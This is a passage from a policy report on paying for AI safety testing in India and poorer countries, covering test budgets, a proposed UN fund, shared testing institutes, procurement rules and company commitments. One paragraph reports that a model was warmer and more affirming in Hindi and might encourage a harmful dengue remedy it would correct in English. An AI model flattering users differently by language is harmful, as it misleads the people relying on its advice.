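| Running the project for six months | one researcher, one coordinator | ₹1,400,000 | salaries of ₹2 million and ₹800,000 a year |
| Total | | about ₹1,736,000 ($18,700) | |

Salaries make up about 80% of the budget and payments to the Kannada speakers only 6%, so the low piece rates make local testing look much cheaper than it is. Doubling the Kannada speakers' pay would add only about 6% to the budget and might attract more careful graders.

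To make the result more reliable, the team should put each question to a model several times, because its answers vary, and measure how often the graders agree. It should also keep perhaps a third of the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Repeating the test on a new model would cost far less than the first round, since the questions and danger criteria would already exist, but someone would have to keep the team together between rounds.

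At this price, India's average annual budget line for safety would pay for about 23 such tests. Testing five sensitive uses in all 22 constitutional languages would cost about ₹19 crore, nearly the whole five-year budget line. Sharing researchers between languages would reduce the cost, but poor translations or a shortage of doctors who speak the language would raise it.

Crowdsourcing is a cheaper way to test models. AI4Bharat, a research group backed by IIT Madras, has opened a public platform where people compare models in Indian languages, including mixed Hindi and English. The Mainstream's *AI4Bharat launches Indic LLM Arena to benchmark AI models for Indian languages* says the platform covers language, context and safety. It can gather far more opinions than a small team, but users who are misinformed about a subject, such as diabetes, may vote for wrong answers.

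### Testing systems in use

Most of these tests examine only the model, although the people at risk use a complete service. Only one of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review reports validation in production. The benchmarks that best reflect local culture contain the least evidence about live systems, probably because the universities that build them rarely run such systems.

Health is the most promising area, since some organisations already work closely with users. Seven of the 14 groups that advised Bhat and colleagues had deployed chatbots, and in the pilot such groups shared real questions from their logs. Jha and colleagues tested a maternal-health assistant that was also in use, but with invented patients. A good evaluation needs both real questions, which show what people ask, and invented cases, for which doctors can decide the right answer beforehand.

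*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) moves closer to testing AI in real use. It studies clinical scribes, software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. The researchers interviewed one person from each of four organisations that build and deploy scribes in India. They also used GPT-5.1 to classify what doctors and patients say in English, Hindi and Telugu conversations, and compared its classifications with those of two human annotators on ten conversations per language. Agreement was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, so an automated grader can do this task fairly well in all three languages.

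The study's main argument is that scribes need testing on real clinical conversations in several languages. A scripted English consultation lacks the interruptions and language changes of a crowded clinic, where a scribe might list as current a drug that the patient has stopped taking. But four interviews with people who make the products cannot show how often that happens. A hospital could find out by having doctors compare a sample of notes with recordings, if patients agreed.

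There is even less evidence from farming and welfare. India's agriculture ministry says its Kisan e-Mitra chatbot has answered more than 9.5 million questions, but that count doesn't measure accuracy. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, farmers would have received more than 95,000 wrong answers. The ministry could have speakers of all 11 of the chatbot's languages check a few thousand past answers against farmers' payment records, which no outside tester can see. To test farming advice, it would have to follow farmers for a season, because the harm from a bad seed recommendation may not be visible until harvest.

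### Incident reports by country

The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both draw largely on news reports. Researchers can therefore use them to count the reported incidents linked to a country, but not to measure how much harm AI does there.

Suppose AI seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year in both Britain and India. Based on the user numbers implied by Microsoft's estimates, that would be about 1,900 people in Britain and 17,200 in India. If newspapers reported one in 100 of the British cases but only one in 5,000 of the Indian cases, a database built from news reports would list 19 incidents for Britain and three for India. A minister who saw those totals might wrongly conclude that AI was safer in India.

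Harm from AI is probably underreported in poorer countries. A farmer may not know that AI wrote the message he followed, and a family whose baby dies after a delayed trip to hospital may never suspect the chatbot's advice. Local newspapers may report the death without mentioning software, or in a language that the database's editors don't read.

The African Hub and the Global South Network plan registers of gender-related harm that could include some of these cases, but a rise in the totals may only mean that reporting has improved. A health ministry would learn more by requiring the supplier of every chatbot it pays for to report the number of missed emergencies and the number of conversations, so that it could calculate a rate.

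### Whether better models will make local tests unnecessary

The optimistic case is stronger than it was in 2023. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in seven languages, including Hindi, and found minimal differences in safety. Developers can also deliberately narrow the gap between languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes filters trained separately for each language to recognise harmful requests. They were right 86% of the time in English and between 84% and 85% in ten Indian languages. In one test that Mustafa and Wu cite, a well-known English-language filter scored 79 out of 100 on Singaporean English and two on Tamil. As developers add more language-specific data, checking for crude failures in major Indian languages will become less useful.

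But buyers cannot assume that each update from the same company is safer than the last. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, although safety instructions on its website improved the results. Hindi is also among the best-served languages of the global south, and none of the seven languages in the Mythos Preview test comes from sub-Saharan Africa. Many people will keep using older or smaller models because they are cheap.

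Models can also refuse equally often in two languages and still advise people differently. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi, with more affirmation and humour, and more rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often questioned users' assumptions. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* reports that the company attributes such differences partly to uneven training data. Warmth may suit many Hindi speakers, but it becomes a safety problem if a model encourages a man who plans to treat his dengue with papaya leaves when he writes in Hindi, yet would correct him in English.

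Better general models will probably remove most failures caused by poor grammar or missing vocabulary. They will help less where the right answer depends on a state's welfare rules, a clinic's stock of drugs or what a phrase means in one district. The Aadhaar and UPI results are consistent with this, since models with perfect scores on harmful requests scored from 20% to 100% on Indian public services. Indian testers should therefore spend less on translating lists of criminal requests and more on having doctors, farm advisers and benefits officers grade the advice models give. They still need a small set of refusal tests in every major language to detect whether an update has made a model less safe in, for example, Kannada.

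## International funds and shared testing bodies

The poorest countries have no equivalent of the IndiaAI Mission to pay for testers. Two kinds of proposal would help them: an international fund that pays for capacity in each country, and a testing body shared by several countries. The main worldwide fund under discussion is a United Nations fund with a $3 billion target. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of any government pledging money to it.

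### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The idea for a global fund came from a UN advisory body, which recommended it in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Its members wanted every country to be able to adapt AI models to local needs and take part in international work on AI. The same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In a passage reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" but committed only to considering his answer.

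The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Secretary-General António Guterres issued in July, sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity, few specialists and usually no AI strategy, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. The proposed fund would concentrate on tiers 0 and 1, where private investors see little prospect of a return. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to a United Nations transcript.

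India would probably not receive any of this money. Guterres expected most recipients to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states, and India already has a national programme with more than 38,000 processors. If the 92 countries in those three groups shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. That is a small sum for building a data centre, but it would pay for more than 400 health tests at the $18,700 estimated for Kannada.

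All contributions would be voluntary, and most would come from governments and philanthropies. Guterres also suggested that technology companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, about $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health agency. In France, the scheme's main backer, airlines must collect the charge. A donation would be less dependable because companies that joined would bear a cost that their competitors avoided.

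A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, including recipients' representatives, would guide the fund's decisions, and independent experts would assess proposals. Guterres did not specify how many seats each group would have, so donors could end up setting the priorities. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which he used as a case study, addresses this problem by dividing its board's votes equally between a donor group and a group that includes recipient governments and affected communities. A decision needs a two-thirds majority in both groups. Committees in each country also design the programmes that the Global Fund pays for. An AI fund could adopt the same voting rule and use similar country committees.

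Guterres listed the fund's purposes as skills, compute, data, models, national strategies and international collaboration. Safety testing is not among them, though nothing in the proposal excludes it. He wanted regulators to learn enough to write risk-based guidelines, and he said the basic package should support "safe experimentation". A ministry could therefore request money for testers under skills, or for a set of test questions under data. It would have to choose between these and other uses of the same grant, such as processors, which a minister can show to voters.

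The method of payment could make this worse. Guterres favours paying some grants in stages as countries reach agreed targets. Under a related scheme, creditors would cancel debt in return for spending on AI, and his example targets are a minimum of computing infrastructure, a number of trained professionals and a national strategy. A country could meet all three and still use untested chatbots in its clinics.

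One remedy is to reserve part of the fund for testing. A 1% share of $3 billion would be $30 million, or about $82,000 a year for each of the 92 countries over four years, enough for about four tests like the Kannada one. Another is to make testing a condition of payment, such as by holding back the last instalment for a public chatbot until the government has tested it in the country's main languages and published the results. Conditional payment would work better than the reserved share in countries that build few systems of their own, because the amount of testing would rise with the number of systems.

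### The Geneva dialogue

Governments discussed the problem at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most others ranked safety first.

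The two priorities overlap, since a course that teaches Malawian nurses to grade a chatbot's advice both builds capacity and improves safety. Still, the ranking suggests that governments would spend an unrestricted grant mainly on computing and general training. Some would object to reserving a share for safety, seeing it as one more condition imposed by rich countries. Letting each government choose which systems to test would partly answer that objection.

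The meeting did not create the fund. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had asked participants to support "the proposed Global Fund on AI" (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). Ten days after the dialogue, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The dialogue's two chairs published their summary in September. The outline in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes a call for "sustained investment" but does not mention the fund.

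A related UN network of training centres has made more progress. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. Nominating a centre is much easier than paying into a fund, because the centre usually already has a host and a budget.

The fund will soon lose its main advocate, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will inherit a UN that Guterres said in January was at risk of "imminent financial collapse", as Franczak and Abrar (2026) recount in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*. Members owe the UN record sums. These arrears would not directly reduce an AI fund, because donations to it would be separate from the UN's own budget. But the donations would come from many of the same treasuries, at a time when aid is shrinking.

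The United States looks especially unlikely to contribute. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A fund for training and computing would not control anyone's AI, but his administration may not be persuaded by that distinction.

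The next dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It is the last the General Assembly has authorised so far. A separate UN task force is due to report in 2027 on funding gaps in digital development. Some governments worried that other new UN work on AI training would duplicate existing programmes, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. They could easily raise the same complaint about the fund, or use the task force as a reason to wait.

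### What donors paid into earlier funds

Donors to voluntary funds often promise more than they pay. Governments agreed to set up the Green Climate Fund in 2010 and pledged about $10 billion to it in 2014. The United States had promised $3 billion but had paid only $1 billion when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. It paid another $1 billion in 2023, under President Biden. The fund was also slow to start, and approved its first projects in November 2015. A similar five-year wait would be even more damaging for AI testing than for climate projects, because the models the planners had in mind would be long out of date.

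Health funds have a better record. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, according to the United Nations. Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. Pledges at a June 2025 summit brought it closer to that goal (World Economic Forum's *Urgent health gaps targeted at UN financing summit, and other health stories*, 2025), but they totaled just over $9 billion, about a quarter short. Donors to health funds can see roughly what their money achieves, since clinics count the children they vaccinate. An AI fund would need a similarly simple measure, such as the number of public systems tested and dangerous failures fixed.

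Gavi can also spend pledges before donors pay them. Some governments sign legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those promises, Gavi receives the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. Guterres suggested similar bonds for AI. Such bonds suit a data centre, which needs a large sum at the start, much better than a team of testers, who need salaries every year. For testing, the binding long-term pledge would be more useful than the bond.

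The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer precedent for combining technology with safety. Its technical cooperation programme helps countries use nuclear techniques in cancer treatment, farming and water management. A government that wants this help must agree to apply the agency's safety standards. Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, recommend the approach for AI because it treats safety as part of development instead of an overhead. They contrast it with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, to show what happens when planners ignore local risks. Bataan is an imperfect example, since allegations of corruption and the Chernobyl accident also turned Filipinos against the plant.

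The IAEA's way of raising money may be even more relevant. Its members set an annual target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, roughly €90 million in the early 2020s, and the agency tells each member its share. Payment is voluntary, but members usually pay around nine-tenths of the target or more. The agency may consider a country's payment record when it allocates help, and recipients pay 5% of the cost of their national programmes. Members still sometimes approve projects for which there is no money, which then wait for a donor.

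| | Green Climate Fund | IAEA technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum sought or pledged | about $10 billion pledged in 2014 | target of roughly €90 million a year |
| How donors set their payments | each chooses its own pledge | each gets a suggested share of the target |
| Payment record | United States paid $2 billion of its first $3 billion, over several years | members usually pay around nine-tenths or more |
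| Main delay | five years from agreement to first projects | some approved projects wait for money |

Dependable funding matters more for testing than a large budget. A fund of $20 million a year could give 40 countries $500,000 each, slightly more than India's average annual budget line for safety. Suggesting a contribution for each donor would keep individual payments small and show who had not paid. Governments might also agree to such a fund sooner than to one of $3 billion, and it could start with a dozen donors.

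The comparison with nuclear technology is limited, however, because a radiotherapy machine rarely enters a country without the government's knowledge, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Safety conditions on aid would cover the systems that governments buy or build with the money, but not a free chatbot that a teenager in Lusaka asks about her medicine.

### Current AI and the development banks

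The French government, several foundations and a few companies launched Current AI, an independent international fund, at the Paris summit in February 2025, with $400 million committed and a goal of $2.5 billion within five years. The contributors include the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations, Google and Salesforce. Because Current AI is independent, it can make grants without first getting 193 governments to agree.

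Current AI supports public-interest data, open-source tools and accountability work, which could include independent testing. The $400 million figure, like the OpenAI Foundation's commitments, does not show how much recipients have been paid. Google's contribution may also create a conflict of interest, because a good test of health chatbots would include Google's models. Current AI could address this by excluding contributors from decisions on testing grants and letting testers publish their results without approval.

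Its founder, Martin Tisné, is sceptical of heavy spending on hardware. At the New Delhi summit he warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because nobody has suitable data or models to run on them, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). He wanted more money for the open-source software that other AI tools depend on, much of which volunteers maintain. He also called the lack of progress on sharing data while protecting privacy "a complete tragedy". Such progress would help safety testers, because hospitals could then let them study real conversations without exposing patients.

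Development banks can provide much larger sums, but mostly as loans. According to the United Nations report, they already fund some AI projects, and Guterres wanted them to lend alongside the Global Fund. No published total seems to exist for their spending on AI safety. A finance ministry has little reason to borrow for testing alone, because testing brings in no revenue to repay the loan. Heavily indebted countries may not be able to borrow at all.

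A bank could more easily include testing in a larger loan. If a health ministry borrowed $50 million for digital records and a chatbot that advises patients whether to visit a clinic, setting aside 1% would provide $500,000 for testing before the launch and after each major update. The bank could make testing a condition of the loan, as development banks already do with environmental assessments of dams. The government would choose the system, and the bank would check that someone independent had tested it. Bank staff would need enough expertise to recognise a poor test, or the assessment would become a formality.

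In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a $10 billion fund for frontier technology in Africa that would anchor a wider $50 billion effort, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026). It would probably seek money from many of the same investors as the stalled Africa AI Fund. Later that month India, the United States, Australia and Japan backed an accelerator to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. The accelerator is only one part of an aid plan of more than $85 million, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026). The Trump administration is evidently willing to support AI abroad with partners it chooses, which makes a small group of donors more realistic than a universal fund.

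### The shared platforms from New Delhi

The New Delhi summit produced several plans to share resources without a common fund. The Global AI Impact Commons is a voluntary platform through which countries can copy and expand uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. The summit's declaration also describes a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration sets no budget for either, though someone still has to check and update the entries and answer users' questions.

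The Impact Commons could spread unsafe systems if it collects only success stories. For example, a farming chatbot that works in Telangana may recommend seeds that no shop in Zambia sells. Each entry should list which languages and situations the developers tested and what went wrong. Adding this information would take developers perhaps a few days if they had already run the tests. If they had not, other governments would at least know that the tests were missing.

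A third platform, MAITRI, would share computing, data and AI models. Together with Kenya and Egypt, senior Indian official Saurabh Garg chaired the working group that proposed it. Joining would be easy because countries could adopt whichever parts they wanted and none would have to contribute. But a country that relies on borrowed processors could lose them whenever the lender needs them at home.

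At the same event, Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance pointed out two practical limits. Signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds, which he considered too slow for sharing computing, and many countries require companies to process data within their borders. Neither is much of an obstacle to testing, which is therefore one of the better uses for a shared platform. The Kannada test would collect 1,590 answers, so a delay of 100 milliseconds on each would add less than three minutes. Questions that testers invent contain no patient data, although real chatbot logs would need more protection.

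The amount of computing needed may be modest. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million hours of GPU time a year and has about 5% of that. India's 38,000 processors, running continuously, could supply 2.5 million hours in under three days. At India's subsidised price of ₹65 an hour, that would cost about ₹16 crore ($1.75 million). The estimate seems low for a whole continent and probably excludes much of the demand that cheap processors would create. But even if the true need is ten times as large, India could lend African testers a useful amount of computing without noticeably slowing its own projects.

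### Sharing tests or a testing institute

The simplest way for countries to share testing is to keep a common store of tests. A Kenyan team might write questions about HIV in Swahili, along with doctors' notes on which answers would be dangerous. A Tanzanian team could download them, replace the names of Kenyan clinics and drugs, test its own ministry's chatbot and add the new questions to the store. The store's administrators would keep some questions secret and run them for any member that asked.

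*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a more ambitious plan with a common testing framework, regional hubs, shared computing and a voluntary trust fund. At a UN conference in Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to share benchmarks and testing capacity, as Tanner and colleagues report. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. A poor country could reasonably accept tests from China as well as from the existing network of safety institutes, provided it can see the questions and reproduce the results.

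In September, 21 governments and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A regional or national institute would still have to check whether a Ugandan clinic's chatbot understands Luganda.

A regional institute would save money mainly on staff and equipment that every testing body needs regardless of its size. The table compares the yearly cost of five national bodies with that of one shared by the same five countries. It assumes that:

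- each national body has a core of six people (such as a director, a lawyer and engineers), and the shared body has ten, at an average of $40,000 each
- computing, access to models and security cost $60,000 for a national body and $120,000 for the shared one
- each country runs ten local tests a year at $19,000, close to the Kannada estimate
- under the shared arrangement, each country also pays $50,000 for a liaison officer and travel.

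| Yearly cost | Five national bodies | One shared body |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |
| Computing, access and security | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Fifty local tests | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Liaison officers and travel | – | $250,000 |
| Total | $2,450,000 | $1,720,000 |

The shared body saves the five countries $730,000, or 30%, which would pay for another 38 tests. On these assumptions, each member avoids $300,000 in core costs but spends $50,000 on liaison, so the total saving is $250,000 for each country, minus a single $520,000 for the shared core. Two countries would save nothing, and three would save about 16%. If universities covered half of the core costs in both arrangements, the saving for five countries would fall to 14%. Local tests cost the same in both arrangements because Amharic speakers cannot grade answers in Kinyarwanda. Countries with a common language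 would save more because they could also share questions and graders.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes governments to agree on a host, a director and a formula for contributions. If that took three years, five modest national teams could have run 150 tests in the meantime. Three countries could agree faster, and Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda would be natural candidates because Swahili is widely spoken in all three. They could set up a shared testing body inside a university, under a contract between their health ministries, and admit other countries later.

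A shared institute might also get better access to models. Nick Clegg complained in 2024 that developers could not deal separately with every country, and one agreement covering five countries would partly address this. But members might disagree about what to publish. A government whose welfare chatbot had failed a test could press the institute to keep the result quiet, and its partners might agree in case they later needed the same favour. The founding agreement should therefore require the institute to publish results after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, except for details that would help an attacker.

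Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues also wanted independent testing beyond the existing institutes and more data on how AI performs in real use. A regional body could collect such data only if its members' ministries and their suppliers handed it over. The body would have no power of its own to withdraw a dangerous chatbot from a clinic, so each government would still need rules on who must act when a system fails a test.

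## National budget rules, public purchasing and company obligations

A government can raise money for AI testing at home instead of waiting for an international fund. It can reserve part of its AI budget, require testing in public contracts, make AI companies pay, or steer charitable money towards safety. India has some experience with all four methods, though mostly outside AI.

### A fixed share of public AI spending

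Under a fixed-share rule, the treasury gives a safety institute and research groups a set percentage of every AI budget the government approves. One per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore outlay would be about ₹104 crore ($11 million), five times the ₹20.46 crore now set aside for safety. The United States set aside 3–5% of its Human Genome Project budget for research on ethical, legal and social effects.

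The amount set aside for safety depends on what the percentage applies to. Spread over five years, 1% of the approved outlay is about ₹21 crore a year, but 1% of the Mission's 2026–27 budget is only ₹10 crore. If the government spends all the money it has planned up to March 2027, 1% of actual spending by then will be about ₹18 crore, less than the present budget line for safety. The rule should therefore apply to the approved outlay or guarantee a minimum in rupees.

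With ₹21 crore a year, India could employ 40 permanent testers at ₹20 lakh each (₹8 crore) and run 50 tests like the one costed for Kannada (₹8.7 crore). That would leave about ₹4 crore for an incident database. The Mission's two safety calls drew interest from many researchers, so slow administration is a bigger worry than a shortage of applicants.

Other science programmes suggest a way around this. In 2025–26 the National Research Foundation, which makes grants, kept ₹1,948 crore of its planned ₹2,000 crore in the revised budget, according to the Takshashila Institution. The government cut the Research, Development and Innovation scheme, which lends through new fund managers, from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore. The foundation could therefore handle university grants for safety while IndiaAI concentrates on hiring testers. Its figures do not prove that the money was spent well, because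 a transfer to the foundation may count as spent before any researcher receives it.

Indian departments also generally lose any money they have not spent by 31 March, which encourages hurried grants at the end of the year. Since the late 1990s, most central ministries have had to earmark 10% of their budgets for the north-eastern states, and in 1998 the government created a pool so that the unspent part would not lapse. Some ministries have still missed the 10% target. A safety share would need a similar pool, at least until the institute has a full staff.

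A ministry could also meet its quota by relabelling cybersecurity work it was already doing. Publishing a list of the AI systems tested each year, with the results, would make this harder to hide. The best time to adopt the rule is before officials divide up the next programme's budget. At the New Delhi summit, the government previewed an "AI Mission 2.0" with more money for research, more computing capacity and help for small businesses to adopt AI, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the event by the consultancy The Asia Group.

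### Testing as a condition of purchase

A public buyer can pay for testing as part of the price of a system. Suppose a state health department wants a chatbot for pregnant women in three languages. Its tender would name the languages and the mistakes that count as dangerous. The department would then choose an independent tester, pay it from a reserved sum and refuse to launch the chatbot until it passed. After the launch, the supplier would report any emergencies the chatbot missed and pay for a new test whenever it changed the underlying model. The department would hold back a final instalment until the supplier had fixed any dangerous failures.

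At the rates used for the Kannada estimate, testing one chatbot in three languages before launch would cost about ₹47 lakh (₹4.7 million). A repeat test would cost about ₹9 lakh if it took the two staff a month. Over a three-year contract with five repeats, the total would be roughly ₹94 lakh, or $101,000. That is 19% of a ₹5 crore contract but 2% of a ₹50 crore contract. Setting aside a flat percentage of contract value would give small projects too little testing, so the buyer should set the testing budget according to the languages and the possible harm. Several states buying the same chatbot could share the cost.

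Before Indian government departments put a website or application online, they must already get a security audit from a firm approved by CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. The audit can find a flaw that would let someone steal patient records, but it doesn't check whether a health chatbot gives good advice. The same system of approved firms could work for AI testing, provided departments don't simply choose the cheapest firm.

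At the summit, the government launched BODH, a platform that lets developers validate AI models on health data while protecting privacy. A hospital buying software to read chest X-rays could now require a good result on Indian scans. BODH will be less useful for detecting a chatbot that fails when a patient describes symptoms in an unexpected way.

The public purchasing agency in Chile, a high-income Latin American country, has published standard tender terms for AI and data-science projects that cover fairness, transparency and data protection. A small municipality without an AI specialist can use these terms instead of writing its own, but it still needs someone to check the supplier's claims.

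Governments can also require testing faster than they can set up the laboratories to do it. In April 2025 India began requiring security tests for internet-connected CCTV cameras, and manufacturers soon complained of delays at the approved laboratories. Similar delays could occur if every state had to test its chatbots before any Assamese-speaking testers were available. A chatbot testing rule could first cover health and welfare systems, then expand as testers become available.

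Many AI systems also reach government without a tender. At the summit, Google announced a $30 million programme to support AI projects in government, and OpenAI is giving education licences to Indian institutions. A purchasing rule that applies only when a department pays would miss donated systems and free pilots. The rule should apply whenever a department puts AI into use, and the donor or the department should pay for the test.

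*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a broader review after deployment. Researchers from poorer countries would lead a report on where AI had helped or harmed people locally, which governments could use to guide policy and funding. The report was to be commissioned once, at the New Delhi summit, rather than required in each contract. The Global South Network's planned safety report would cover some of the same topics. Both reports would be more useful if contracts required suppliers to release test results and failure rates.

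The Indian government has published case studies of 170 "proven" AI uses in areas such as health, farming and education. The Asia Group expects these case studies to influence purchasing, and adding test results to each one would be a cheap first step.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026 AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two voluntary promises. The companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They will also strengthen testing across languages and cultures, working with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise. The companies can choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

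Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. The Asia Group names 11: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the 11 is Chinese, so the promises may not benefit the many Africans who use DeepSeek.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments do not require any company to pay anyone, and a company could apparently comply by adding one Hindi benchmark. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentioned no measure of success or supervisory body when he announced them, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

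The usage information is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The companies promised it for economic policy, but it could also help safety testers. If OpenAI published how many people ask health questions in Assamese, testers could decide whether to test those before, say, farming questions in Gujarati. National totals would not help, so the Indian government should ask for figures by language and subject, leaving out groups so small that someone could identify a user.

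The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. Companies can report at any time, but only reports received by 1 September 2026 count towards the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A Brookings analysis found that the format makes reports hard to compare and that the framework needs stronger verification. One company might report a score for medical advice in Tamil and another an average over 40 languages, so a reader could not tell which model was safer for a Tamil-speaking patient.

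In July 2026, Anthropic linked two parts of its work to the New Delhi commitments. These were its Economic Index, which analyses millions of anonymised conversations, and its multilingual tests, which increasingly use questions and judgements from native speakers. When it opened its Bengaluru office, Anthropic announced that it was also building tests for farming and law with Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Indian nonprofits. The Economic Index began a year before the summit, so it does not show that the commitments changed what the company does.

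The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also cites the commitments. The forum, an industry body, notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. It suggests full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. However, the paper focuses on weapons and cyberattacks and does not address most everyday harms.

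Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) worry in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that the commitments could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly, tell the communities they consult what changed, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also object to schemes that let companies choose their own evaluators, under which a company could respond to a harsh result by hiring a more lenient one the following year.

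If companies paid into a shared fund before an independent panel chose the testers, no company could select its own. Testing 13 models, one from each signatory, on five sensitive uses in India's 22 constitutional languages would cost about ₹27.5 crore ($3 million), or about $230,000 per company. This estimate uses the Kannada rates and assumes no increase in core staff.

The United States is relying on audits that companies arrange themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Even a competent, honest auditor could hesitate to lose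 such a client. India could at least ask the companies to have the auditors cover Indian languages.

### Spending shares and levies

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for a compulsory share. It calls on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, as VentureBeat reported. The version published in *Science* in 2024 kept the figure, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. As a rough comparison, a third of the IndiaAI Mission's outlay would be about ₹3,460 crore, which is 169 times its present budget line for safety and more than any Indian institution could soon spend on it.

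If the rule applied to developers, each company would mainly pay its own staff from its yearly research budget. This spending could improve models for everyone, but most of it would stay in California and London. Companies would also have a strong incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety, and outsiders could not easily detect this.

An additional condition could send some of the money abroad. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and must therefore spend $3.3 billion on safety. If it had to spend 1% of the safety money on testing in the countries where people use its products, divided by number of users, India's share would be nearly $6 million, since India now has about 17% of the world's AI users. That amount, from one company, is about 13 times the average annual budget line for safety.

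A levy would bring the money to India more directly. A charge of ₹1 a year for each of India's roughly 172 million users would raise about ₹17 crore, four times the present average annual funding for safety. However, users are hard to count. A levy on Indian revenue would be easier to audit but would raise little from companies that give their products away.

India has already tried taxing foreign digital companies. From 2016 its equalisation levy took 6% of what Indian businesses paid foreign companies for online advertising. The Indian advertiser deducted the tax and passed it to the government, so India could collect it even when the foreign company had no office there. In 2020 India added a 2% levy on foreign companies' online sales of goods and services to Indian customers. At its peak the levy raised roughly ₹4,000 crore a year, about a thousand times what India budgets for AI safety.

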